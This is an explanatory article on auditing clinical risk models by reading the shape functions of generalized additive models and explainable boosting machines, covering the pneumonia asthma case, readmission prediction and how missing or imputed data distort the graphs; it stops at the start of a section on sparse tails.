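# Auditing clinical prediction models by reading them: what intelligible models reveal before deployment, and what they hide

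## What is an intelligible model, and what does an audit of one look for?

A clinical predictor is a model that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome, such as death or readmission to hospital, from their recorded data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes two examples. The first uses 46 inputs, such as age, temperature and blood tests, to estimate the probability that a patient with pneumonia will die, so that a hospital can admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. The second uses 3,956 inputs to estimate the probability that a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days.

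An intelligible or "glass-box" model is one that people can display and read in full, without a separate explanation method. The models discussed here are displayed as sets of graphs, and inspection means reading those graphs to judge what the model has learned. An audit is the wider examination of a predictor before use, and may include inspection along with other checks. Other kinds of readable model include scorecards (which add up whole-number points), rule lists (chains of if-then statements) and neural additive models (which draw each graph with a small neural network).

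### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a predictor by fitting it on some patients and comparing its predictions with the outcomes of the rest. Caruana and colleagues had data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom died. They used 9,847 patients for fitting and 4,352 for testing. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about fifteen of every hundred patients with a predicted risk of 15% have the outcome.

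Good results on both show that the model predicts well for patients whom the same hospitals recorded and treated in the same way. They show little more, because the test data share any flaws in the training data. If staff skipped a blood test whenever someone looked well, or if one kind of patient did well because doctors gave them early and aggressive care, the pattern appears in both sets of data. A model that learns either pattern scores better on the test, which is how a pneumonia model can treat asthma as protective and still score very well. Testing on later patients helps somewhat. Caruana and colleagues fitted their readmission model on data from 2011 and 2012 and tested it on data from 2013, but all three years came from one collaboration with one large hospital, so the test would not reveal a lasting habit of care or record-keeping there.

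### Log-odds, shape functions and interaction terms

The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p/(1 − p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, a risk of 27% has −1, 12% has −2 and 5% has −3. A log-odds total s corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^−s).

The models add contributions in log-odds because adding probabilities can give a total above 1. InterpretML's *What the FAQ* gives the example of two inputs that each contribute 0.6, which would total 1.2. Log-odds can take any value, so any sum of contributions is valid. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the patient's starting odds.

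A generalized additive model (GAM) computes the log-odds of an outcome by adding a baseline and one function of each input. The graph of each function, called a shape function or, in some papers, a risk function, shows the input's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The restriction to straight lines matters in medicine because a straight line cannot rise at both ends. In the pneumonia model, risk is low for temperatures from 36 to 40°C, somewhat higher for colder patients and much higher for patients above 40.5°C. The curve for age is simpler. It stays at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero near 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86.

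A GAM assumes that a fever adds the same amount to the log-odds at 20 as at 80. Where that is wrong, the model needs an interaction term, a function of two inputs together, which software draws as a heat map with one input on each axis and the contribution as colour. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, gave the name GA2M to a GAM with a small number of such terms. Its formula is

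g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not, so E[y] is the risk. The function g converts a risk into log-odds, and b₀ is the baseline. Each fⱼ is the shape function of one input, and each fᵢⱼ is an interaction term for a pair of inputs. A GA2M is usually defined as including only selected pairs, which matters because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs, which make 1,035 possible pairs, but it includes only 10 of them, so there are 56 terms to look at.

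Making a model readable can make it less accurate. The loss was tiny for readmission, where the GA2M had an AUC of 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best unreadable model and 0.7523 for logistic regression. It was larger in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026), which modelled ground movement in an earthquake and got 0.88 from a readable model against 0.92 from an ordinary boosted-tree model. Developers therefore have to make the comparison on their own data.

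### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the widely used form of GA2M. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released it in InterpretML, an open-source software package that shares its name with their paper. Hsiao and colleagues explain the fitting procedure equation by equation in their work on earthquakes, and the same procedure applies to patient data.

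The software first cuts each continuous input into narrow ranges called bins, and treats all patients in a bin alike. InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists current defaults of at most 1,024 bins for an input on its own and 64 for an input in a pair. Patients with no recorded value get a separate bin. An auditor has to know about that bin because the standard graphs may leave it out. InterpretML's *EBM Internals* reproduces a warning that the graphs do not display missing values, and that users must look up the score for them by hand or recode them as an extreme number.

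Fitting then starts from the same prediction for every patient, the log-odds of the outcome in the training data. The residual is the gap between this prediction and what happened to each patient. The software fits a very small decision tree to the residuals using a single input. With the default of two leaves, the tree makes one cut, say at age 67, and assigns one value to younger patients and another to older ones. The software adds a small fraction of that tree to the model (the learning rate, 0.015 by default for yes-or-no outcomes), recomputes the residuals and moves on to the next input. After the last input it returns to the first, and it may repeat this cycle thousands of times. It stops when predictions for a set-aside portion of patients no longer improve.

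Ordinary boosted trees also add up many small corrections, but one of their trees may cut on age, then on blood pressure, then on age again, and nobody can afterwards separate the parts. An EBM tree in this stage uses one input only. All the trees for input j therefore add up to a single step-shaped curve:

fⱼ(xⱼ) = η · [hⱼ₁(xⱼ) + hⱼ₂(xⱼ) + … + hⱼₖ(xⱼ)]

where η is the learning rate and each h is one tree. The fitted model can store this curve as a lookup table with one number per bin.

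The small steps and the rotation deal with inputs that carry overlapping information, such as blood urea and creatinine, which both reflect how well the kidneys work. If the software took one large step on urea first, it would credit urea with the effect of both. With tiny alternating steps, it divides the credit between them, and Nori and colleagues say that the order of the inputs then does not matter. Recent versions no longer rotate strictly. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, release 0.5.1 of February 2024 switched on "greedy" steps and smoothing by default. This may change the graphs, so anyone comparing an old audit with a new one needs to know which version was used for each.

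The software then adds pairs of inputs. According to a tutorial by Caruana (2020), it freezes the single-input curves, computes the residuals they leave unexplained, and uses a quick method called FAST to rank all possible pairs by how well they match those residuals. The user decides how many pairs to keep, and the same boosting procedure fits them. The number of pairs largely determines how much there is to read. The current default for yes-or-no outcomes is three pairs per input, which for 46 inputs would mean 138 heat maps instead of 10. InterpretML's own guidance is to choose the number mainly for readability.

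Different sets of graphs can represent the same model. If we subtract 1 from every point on one curve and 2 from every point on another, then add 3 to the baseline, the graphs change but every patient's risk stays the same. To settle on one version, the software centres each term by subtracting its average over the training patients and adding that amount to the baseline. Zero on a graph then marks the input's average contribution, and values above or below zero raise or lower the risk relative to that average. Caruana and colleagues add that one can delete a centred term without biasing the predictions overall. That is a good approximation, but strictly the deletion preserves the average log-odds rather than the average risk, and the two can differ. Two patients with risks of 1% and 19% have an average risk of 10%, while the average of their log-odds corresponds to a risk of about 5%.

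Finally, the software repeats the fitting on many random subsamples of the patients and averages the resulting curves, a technique called bagging. The current default is 14 subsamples; Caruana and colleagues used 100 for pneumonia. The error bars on an EBM graph show the standard deviation of the curve's height across these fits at each point. They are wide where a somewhat different draw of patients would have moved the curve, typically where patients are few. InterpretML calls them rough estimates and puts a histogram of the data under each graph to help in reading them. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, call the resampling "only heuristically justified". A fault that every subsample shares also does not widen the bars.

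### One patient's risk

For example, an invented pneumonia model has a baseline of −2.20 and scores an elderly patient with raised blood urea and a history of asthma. The software finds the patient's bin in each table and adds up the numbers. To keep the sum short, all other terms are zero for this patient.

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | 10% |
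| Age | +0.35 | −1.85 | 14% |
| Blood urea | +0.40 | −1.45 | 19% |
| Asthma | −0.25 | −1.70 | 15% |

The final risk is 1/(1 + e^1.70), or about 15%. Without the asthma term it would be about 19%. If the hospital admitted everyone above 17%, it would send this patient home only because of the asthma term.

The same −0.25 changes the risk by a different amount for other patients. For a patient whose log-odds would otherwise be −4.00, it lowers the risk from 1.8% to 1.4%. A shape function gives the exact change in log-odds, but the resulting change in risk depends on the patient's other features. A reader who mistakes the vertical axis for percentage points will misjudge the effect.

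### Three questions for an audit

An auditor compares each of the model's graphs with medical knowledge and with what is known about how the data arose. The auditor checks whether risk moves in the expected direction, whether it turns near the values that doctors regard as abnormal, and whether the size of the effect is believable. The pneumonia model's curve for blood urea passes, since healthy values are 10 to 20 and the curve shows low risk below 30 and higher risk from 50 to 200. The asthma term fails at once. The implications of a pass or failure depend on which of three questions the auditor is asking: what the model computes, whether that is true of the data, or whether it is safe for the intended decision.

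An auditor can see directly what the model computes, because the graphs and the baseline together are the model. If the asthma graph stands at −0.25, the model subtracts 0.25 for every patient with asthma, apart from any interaction term that also involves asthma. The limit is how many terms an auditor has the patience to read. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues did not try to present them all; they showed the six that raised the risk most for each of three patients. For models that nobody can read, auditors use post hoc explanation, in which a separate method such as SHAP or LIME summarises the model's behaviour by analysing how its outputs relate to its inputs. The summary is an approximation and can differ from what the model does.

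It is harder to tell from the graph whether a curve reflects a real pattern in the data. The pneumonia model's predicted risk falls after age 100, but Caruana and colleagues doubted that the fall was real, since very few patients were over 95 and the error bars were wide enough to allow a flat line. For other details of the age curve, they could not tell whether the cause was overfitting, a correlation or interaction with another variable, or a real change in people's lives such as retirement. Inspecting the graph raised these questions, but answering them takes counts of patients, models fitted to fresh samples, or knowledge of clinical practice. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, go further and urge restraint in calling such models interpretable at all, because quite different sets of curves can predict equally well.

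A pattern can also be true of the data but wrong as a guide to action. The earthquake model of Hsiao and colleagues treated very shallow groundwater as protective, which contradicts what engineers know. The pattern was in the training data, where the ground had spread at only 2 of the 21 sites with such groundwater. Hsiao and colleagues suspected that something the model had no data on, such as soil type, had kept the other sites in place. Asthma in the pneumonia records is a similar case, with medical care as the missing factor. Whether it is safe to keep such a pattern depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths among patients who will all receive the usual care could keep the asthma term, but a hospital deciding whom to send home could not, because the records contain little evidence of how asthmatic patients fare without that care, and no graph drawn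 from those records can supply it.

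## What did the pneumonia model show?

Researchers had already found the asthma pattern in the mid-1990s, during the Cost-Effective Health Care project, before Caruana and colleagues published their model in 2015. In that project, the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One of the project's programs produced if-then rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with a history of asthma. The project's neural networks predicted better, but nobody could read them. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team therefore chose not to use the networks on patients and went ahead with logistic regression.

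Caruana worked on the project himself, but he gave this account two decades later, and the project's published papers support only part of it.

### The data and the rule learner

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models, including logistic regression, a neural network and the rule learner. They used the same 14,199 patients as the 2015 study. The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 American states, mostly from 1987 and 1988. Every patient was an inpatient, so the records had no outcomes for patients treated at home. The researchers had to assume that an inpatient with a very low probability of death would also have had a very low probability of death at home. They acknowledged this assumption and added that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to home or hospital,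 which would be unethical. If asthmatic patients survived because of their hospital care, the asthma rule is a case where the assumption fails.

The database held the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor in an emergency department has to decide whether to admit a patient before those 48 hours begin. Some of the inputs may therefore reflect what happened after admission.

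*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner as two programs. The first searched the training data for conditions associated with survival or death. One of its rules classified patients under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 as low risk, and another classified patients with a systolic blood pressure below 60 as high risk. The second program chose a subset of these rules, weighting a death in the low-risk group much more heavily than a survivor in the high-risk group, by a ratio the researchers could vary. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of at most about 1% in the low-risk group. The rules met that standard at a ratio of 30 to 1, when they placed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group and 15 of those died.

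Where rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger sum. So an asthma rule would not have sent anyone home on its own, but it could have changed the decision when the sums were close. The final rule sets in the 1997 comparison had between 90 and 427 rules, which people can read, but not quickly.

### What the papers record about asthma

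The asthma rule does not appear in any of the project's papers discussed here. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their 47 inputs but print only the two sample rules above. They were presenting a method and deliberately played down its results, so the omission is not evidence against the story. In the 1997 comparison, Cooper and colleagues also include asthma as an input, but they mention neither an asthma rule nor intensive care.

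*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later paper from the same group, used different patients: 2,287 people from five institutions, some of them treated at home. Asthma is not among the 22 variables in its final 35 rules. The researchers predicted "dire outcomes", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic patient who went straight to intensive care with respiratory failure and recovered would count as a dire outcome, which would make asthma look more dangerous. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the older data, where death was the only outcome counted. Caruana and colleagues say only that it came from "one of the pneumonia datasets".

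There is little doubt that the pattern exists in the older data, because the GA2M found it again in 2015, and Caruana and colleagues say that the original logistic regression had also learned it. The cause is less certain. In 2015 they stated as fact that asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went directly to intensive care. Caruana gave a more cautious account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). When the team asked its doctors about the rule, the doctors said that such patients were probably admitted to the hospital at once, "or possibly even to the ICU". They added that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

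None of these accounts gives the number of asthmatic patients, their death rate, or the share who went to intensive care. The 2005 data included both asthma and intensive care, so a comparison was possible, but Cooper and colleagues do not report one.

If intensive care explains these patients' lower risk, sending them home because of the model's prediction could kill some of them. If the explanation is that they arrived earlier in the illness, part of their lower risk might remain with prompt treatment at home. Because lives are at stake, doctors have good reason to assume the more dangerous explanation, but the graph looks the same under both.

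The claim that the neural networks had learned the pattern is also an inference. Caruana and colleagues argue that if the rule learner had found it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". Two years later, in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana (2017) wrote "probably" instead of "certainly". The inference is reasonable, since the networks had the same asthma input and fitted the data more closely. The team could have tested it by switching the asthma input on and off for the same patients and comparing the predicted risks.

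Such a test works only for a problem that somebody has already thought of, and this was the team's main worry. They knew several ways to correct a network's error about asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they did not know what other errors it might contain. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnancy. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective, and the team would have had no rule to alert them to the error.

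### What the team gave up

The neural network was the most accurate model, but a readable model came close. Caruana and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.86 for the network against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. Those figures match Cooper and colleagues (2005), but the details in that paper make the gap look less impressive. Cooper and colleagues trained each method on samples of increasing size. Logistic regression reached 0.829 with 800 patients and then fell to 0.774 with all 1,601, perhaps, they suggest, because of how it selected variables. The rule learner, which produced the readable model, scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant.

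Caruana and colleagues report that the network's AUC on the older data was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. Cooper and colleagues (1997) used the death rate among patients whom a model predicted to survive as their main measure, rather than AUC, and found all eight models within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that a study would need about 450,000 patients on average to distinguish logistic regression from one of the other models.

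The researchers also had a practical reason to prefer small models. Doctors in the 1990s might have to work out the risk on paper, which is possible with ten numbers but impractical with the network's roughly 600. The 1997 paper says that it is hard to inspect a trained network or add medical knowledge to it, so legibility was already a concern at the time. But the published record does not show that the asthma rule determined the choice of model.

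The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, recommends looking for the most accurate model possible. Its neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, of whom 5 had a dire outcome. The doctors had sent home 280, also with 5 dire outcomes. Cooper and colleagues estimated from the difference in admissions that the United States would save about $1.5 billion a year. The estimate relies on the same assumption as before, since 132 of those 394 patients had actually been in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. The paper discusses the assumption at length without mentioning asthma, the obvious example of how it can fail.

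### The model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues reused the older data and its division into training and test patients. They compared the same five methods on this data and on their readmission data.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
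| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Random forests and boosted trees are hard to read because they combine many decision trees, and the pneumonia column shows no loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model instead. The exact order of the models is not firmly established, because the test set contained 451 deaths, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 0.01 in each figure, although comparing models on the same patients is somewhat more precise. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression seems to come from using continuous measurements directly, whereas experts had cut them into ranges in advance for logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

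The researchers chose 10 pairs of features for the GA2M by testing on held-out data. Many of the model's graphs agree with ordinary medical knowledge. Risk climbs steeply as the breathing rate rises from 28 to 60 breaths a minute. A diastolic blood pressure between 20 and 50 (60 to 80 is normal) can add up to one point to the log-odds. The heat map of age and cancer shows that cancer raises the risk, most of all for the youngest patients. The heart rate curve has an odd gap because missing and normal values were coded as zero.

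The asthma graph again showed a lower predicted risk of death, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in these two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care. They recommended further investigation before anyone removed or redrew the terms, but reported no such investigation.

How a clinician explains the chest pain graph can depend on the input's label. The 1997 list of the same 46 inputs calls it "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing that comes from the lining of the lungs and is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. The 2015 paper calls it "history of chest pain", which suggests an old heart complaint and a patient whom doctors already watch closely. A clinician who saw the older label might still think of early treatment, since pain brings people to a doctor, but might equally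 think of a different kind of infection or a younger patient.

The list of suspect predictors also changes between accounts. Caruana names asthma, chest pain and heart disease in both of his 2017 presentations, but leaves out chronic lung disease. The data contain separate inputs for congestive heart failure and ischaemic heart disease, and he does not say which he means. The 2015 paper prints only 28 of the model's 56 terms, and ischaemic heart disease is not among them.

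Even the asthma graph shows only part of the model's response to asthma. One of the 46 inputs is the number of diseases a patient has, and the 1997 list shows that asthma is one of the ten conditions counted. A patient with asthma and none of the other nine therefore gets the asthma score and also moves from zero to one on the disease-count curve, where the predicted risk is higher. The full response is the sum of the two. An auditor who looks only at the asthma graph will overestimate how much asthma lowers the predicted risk, and will get the direction wrong if the disease count outweighs the asthma score.

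The researchers knew about the asthma pattern before they started, so finding it shows that a fault of this kind is visible in the graphs, but not that a newcomer would have noticed it. The suspect patterns for chest pain and heart disease are better evidence that inspection can reveal unfamiliar faults. According to Caruana, the rule learner had produced no rules about either, and the team recognised the patterns only when they saw the new graphs. Reading one model therefore does not reveal everything another model may have learned from the same records.

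Nobody had an independent list of the faults in the data, so we can't tell whether the graphs revealed nearly all of them or only the few that struck someone as odd. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its purpose. He has looked at many such models, so his impression deserves some weight, but he gave no count to support it.

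The 2015 study also did not give doctors a corrected model. The nearest evidence is a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, cited by Cooper and colleagues (2005). In that trial, giving clinicians a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. This supports using risk predictions in this decision, but the trial did not compare an inspected model with an uninspected one, so it cannot show the value of inspection.

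### The jumps in the age curve

Caruana and colleagues examined the age curve more closely than any other. It has much more detail than the graph for asthma, which is a yes-or-no input. Besides the general rise in risk, they point to a small jump at about age 67 and another at about 86. The older logistic regression model grouped age into ten bands, and it could not have shown these jumps because each falls inside a band (64 to 68 and 84 to 88).

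The error bars are fairly narrow between 65 and 70, which makes the jump at 67 more credible. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as the cause, because people who stop work may become less active, change their health insurance, or wait longer to see a doctor, and pneumonia is far more dangerous when treated late. This is plausible, although they put retirement at around 65, two years before the jump. The error bars are wider at 86. The jump there may arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently, perhaps without noticing, or it may be an accident of fitting.

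Above age 85, the predicted risk stays high but stops rising, which is strange. Treatment might work equally well at all ages above 85, other illnesses might kill these patients first, or the model might have missed a real increase. The researchers doubted the predicted fall in risk after 100, though they mention in a footnote that people who reach such an age may be unusually robust. Caruana's 2017 slides list "Age 105 is safer than Age 95" alongside asthma as things the model had learned. More data on patients over 100 would probably correct the age curve, but more records from the same hospitals would only confirm the asthma term.

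For details like these Caruana and colleagues offer five rival explanations:

1. The model has overfitted, so that the detail belongs to these particular patients and would vanish in a new sample.
2. Age is correlated with another input, and the curve has taken over some of that input's effect.
3. Age interacts with another input, and a single curve can show only a blurred average.
4. Age is correlated or interacts with something that nobody recorded.
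5. The detail is real, as it would be if retirement or a change of insurer altered people's risk.

Developers can investigate the first three explanations with the data they have or with more of the same kind. They can fit the model to fresh samples, add or remove inputs to see whether the curve moves, or include further pairs of inputs. Caruana and colleagues propose fresh samples for the jump at 86 but do not report the result. The fourth and fifth explanations are harder to separate because both predict a jump that persists in every new sample from similar hospitals. The data had no input for retirement, for example, so someone would have to record when patients retired and how they were insured, then check whether the jump follows those events or age itself.

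### Reading three patients instead of the model

The readmission model was too large to examine this way. Its training data covered 195,901 patients, about 9% of whom returned within 30 days, and 500 of its 4,456 terms combined two variables. Caruana and colleagues looked at a few complete graphs. In one, a handful of recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, while a hundred or more in a year lowered it. They explained that many people with so many visits were on dialysis and under regular care. Otherwise, they examined only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most.

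The first patient had a predicted risk of 93%. Of the top six terms, the first four counted hospital stays: 40 in all, 19 of them in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The other two were large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. The second patient's predicted risk was also 93%. The top six terms were all drugs, mostly for cancer or the side effects of its treatment, which suggested aggressive chemotherapy and a cancer that was responding badly. The third patient had treatable conditions, little recent hospital care and a predicted risk of 8.7%, close to the average. A doctor would find all three descriptions believable.

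They are far from complete, however. An average patient has log-odds of about −2.3 and the first patient has +2.6, a distance of nearly 5 points. The six terms add up to 1.5. More than two thirds of the distance therefore came from terms that the reader does not see, and the same holds for the second patient. (Caruana and colleagues say that the second patient's six terms triple the odds of readmission. A sum of 1.54 multiplies them by about 4.7, so the log scale can trip up its own experts.)

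The third patient shows a more serious limit for an audit. The six listed terms raise this patient's log-odds by about 0.2, yet the final risk is slightly below average, so the remaining terms together must have lowered the log-odds by slightly more. The list leaves these out because it starts with the terms that raise the risk most. A term like asthma in the pneumonia model, which makes a patient look safer than they are, would come near the end of the full ranking, and a doctor who read six terms for every patient in the hospital might never see it.

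## What do data faults look like in a shape function?

A list of six terms per patient can leave out the one that matters, so an auditor has to read whole graphs. This is quicker if the auditor knows what marks common faults leave. For example, a spike at a single value usually has a different cause from a long flat stretch. But most marks have more than one possible cause, and the auditor needs checks outside the graph to tell them apart.

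### A routine for reading one graph

An auditor should write down the expected shape before looking at the fitted one. For heart rate, that might be a curve lowest between 60 and 100 beats a minute and rising on both sides. The order matters because people can explain almost any shape once they have seen it. Caruana and colleagues thought of retirement after seeing pneumonia risk jump at age 67, and they could have explained a jump at 62 or 70 just as easily.

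The auditor can then go through the graph in this order:

1. Check the units and range of the horizontal axis, and look for values that no living patient could have.
2. Look at the histogram under the curve to see where the patients are. A tall, isolated bar means that many patients share one exact value, which is rare for real measurements.
3. Compare the direction of the curve with the written expectation.
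4. Note the exact value of each jump, spike or dip, and whether the curve returns to its old level straight afterwards.
5. For each flat stretch, find out whether the patients there have similar risks or whether there are no patients there at all.
6. Count the patients in the tails before interpreting their height.
7. Look up the score for missing values, which the standard EBM graph leaves out, and the number of patients who receive it.

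It helps to view each curve both on a common scale and up close. Caruana and colleagues drew all the pneumonia curves on the same vertical scale so that readers could compare their sizes, but this makes small oddities hard to see. In their readmission model, babies up to two months old have a score of −0.04, while those between 3 and 15 months have a slightly positive score. The youngest babies score lower because a birth in the hospital counts as a hospital stay, and a newborn who goes home is usually healthy. This dip is larger than the rise for people over 90 (+0.03), but a reader can see it only by stretching out the first two years of the age axis.

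The check on units and range is easy to skip. MIMIC-II, a widely used database of intensive care patients at one Boston hospital, includes the P/F ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air they breathe. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) treats a ratio near 1000 as a sign of good lungs. But a healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of about 450, and at sea level a true ratio cannot go much above 700. A value near 1000 probably comes from a recording error, such as pairing a blood sample from a patient on extra oxygen with the oxygen fraction of ordinary air. Those patients may well be at low risk, but their risk is plotted at the wrong P/F ratio.

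### Zeros that mean "normal" or "not measured"

The heart rate curve in the pneumonia model is flat across the normal range. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that nobody had a value between 40 and 120. Chen and colleagues, who used the same data, put the gap at 38 to 125. Whoever prepared the records had apparently entered a zero for every normal or unmeasured heart rate.

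Chen and colleagues report that the model subtracts 0.04 at zero, where patients with a normal pulse are recorded, and adds 0.22 across the normal range, which has no patients. The patients on either side of that gap had very slow or very fast pulses, so the model filled it with a score closer to theirs. The difference of 0.26 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.3. A patient's predicted risk would rise from 10% to 12.6% because a nurse had entered a healthy pulse of 75 instead of leaving it out.

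This does no harm as long as the hospital keeps entering zeros. If it buys monitors that record every pulse automatically, the predicted risk of most patients will rise immediately. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test patients have the same zeros. Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same mistake, because they would also have no data in the gap.

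Most patients in the pneumonia data also have a zero for blood urea, and the model predicts a lower risk for them. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. If so, the low score at zero reflects a doctor's judgement rather than the patient's kidney function, and it will hold only where doctors order tests in the same way.

Zero is a real value for some inputs, such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The auditor therefore has to check whether a living patient could have a zero, and then ask the people who kept the records what they meant by it. The histogram shows whether a flat stretch of the curve has any patients in it. The pneumonia model's age curve is also flat from 18 to 50, but there are patients throughout that range, so the data do support a similar risk for those ages.

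### A drop at the average value

Many developers impute missing values, or fill them in, before fitting a model. The simplest method is to give every patient with a missing value the average of the others. In MIMIC-II, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio, and Chen and colleagues report that all of them had received the average, 323.6. The EBM's curve drops sharply at that value and climbs again right after it.

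Doctors had not measured the ratio in patients whose breathing seemed fine, so a large group of fairly healthy people sits at 323.6, among a smaller number of patients who really had that ratio and whose lungs were impaired. The model gives both groups the same low score. That score is right for the larger group, so overall accuracy barely suffers, but it underestimates the risk of the patients with a genuine reading. To fix this, the developer has to give the missing values their own code in the data. Redrawing the curve would not work, because any single height will be wrong for one of the groups.

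Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found the same drop in MIMIC-II but put the average at 332. They also showed that a GAM made of smooth curves cannot follow such a sharp drop and instead underestimates risk from about 300 to 600.

Someone who saw only the graph might take the drop for an effect of treatment, especially as doctors use a P/F ratio of 300 as a cut-off in diagnosing lung failure. To help tell a treatment effect from an effect of filling in missing values, the auditor can compute the column's average and see whether it falls on the drop, since filling in the average leaves the column's average unchanged. The same check works for the median. A drop close to the average is also suspicious, because somebody may have computed the average before removing some patients from the data. Chen and colleagues automated this comparison, and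 their program flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, whose graph had a spike too small for them to have noticed by eye.

More elaborate imputation can make the fault harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other inputs, and a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the values of similar patients. Both gave the unmeasured patients a wide range of rather low P/F ratios, so the curve had no single spike, but these healthy patients lowered the predicted risk for ill patients at ratios anywhere from 0 to 800. On the curve for blood urea, the same methods left many small spikes that a reader could easily mistake for noise.

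To expose damage from imputation, Chen and colleagues shift all the imputed values beyond the largest measured one before fitting, so the EBM learns a separate curve for them. They then shift that curve back and plot it on the same axis as the curve for the measured values. Where the two agree, the imputation has done little damage. For the P/F ratio, the curve for imputed values was much lower than the curve for measured ones. The method needs a record of which values were measured, and a hospital that provides data with the gaps already filled may no longer have one.

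### Why the value is missing

The score for missing values can combine different groups of patients. Chen and colleagues examined American records of births and infant deaths from 2013, in which the father's education could be missing for two reasons. Some parents declined to answer, and their babies had a slightly raised risk of dying within a year. Another 10% of records came from areas still using a 1989 birth certificate that didn't ask about the father's education, and those babies had a slightly lower risk than average. The records used a separate code for each reason. With a single code, the scores would have partly cancelled out, and a missing answer would have seemed hardly to matter. The areas with the old certificate were also switching to the new one, so a score from 2013 would soon describe a different group of families.

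If values are missing purely by chance, the patients without them should have average risk, and the score for missing values should be close to zero. Chen and colleagues turned this into a test by dividing the score by its standard error. They compared it with Little's test, a standard method from 1988, on data from which they had deleted some ages. When they deleted 20% or 30% of ages at random, their test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, against 7% and 5.5% for Little's. They present this as an advantage, but they had set the threshold to allow false alarms in 5% of datasets, so Little's test was performing about as it should. When the deletions depended on the patients' other features, Little's test detected this every time and theirs about 90% of the time. On these figures, Little's test is the better detector. The EBM score is still useful because it shows which way the missing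 group's risk differs and by how much. A score of zero is only weak evidence that values are missing by chance, because high-risk and low-risk patients within the missing group may cancel each other out.

Another approach is to fit a second EBM that predicts whether a value is missing. For sodium in MIMIC-II, this model had an AUC of about 0.98, and its most important input was bilirubin, a test of liver function. Having any bilirubin result, high or low, lowered the log-odds of a missing sodium value by 0.4, while having none raised them by 0.93 on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this to doctors ordering tests in sets. The comprehensive metabolic panel covers both bilirubin and sodium, so a patient who had it has a result for each. Blood urea was more often missing in patients with a temperature between 36 and 37.5°C, which suggests that doctors are less likely to order the test for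 someone without a fever. That fits the explanation Caruana and colleagues gave for the zeros in the pneumonia data, although the data here come from a different hospital.

### Tails with few patients

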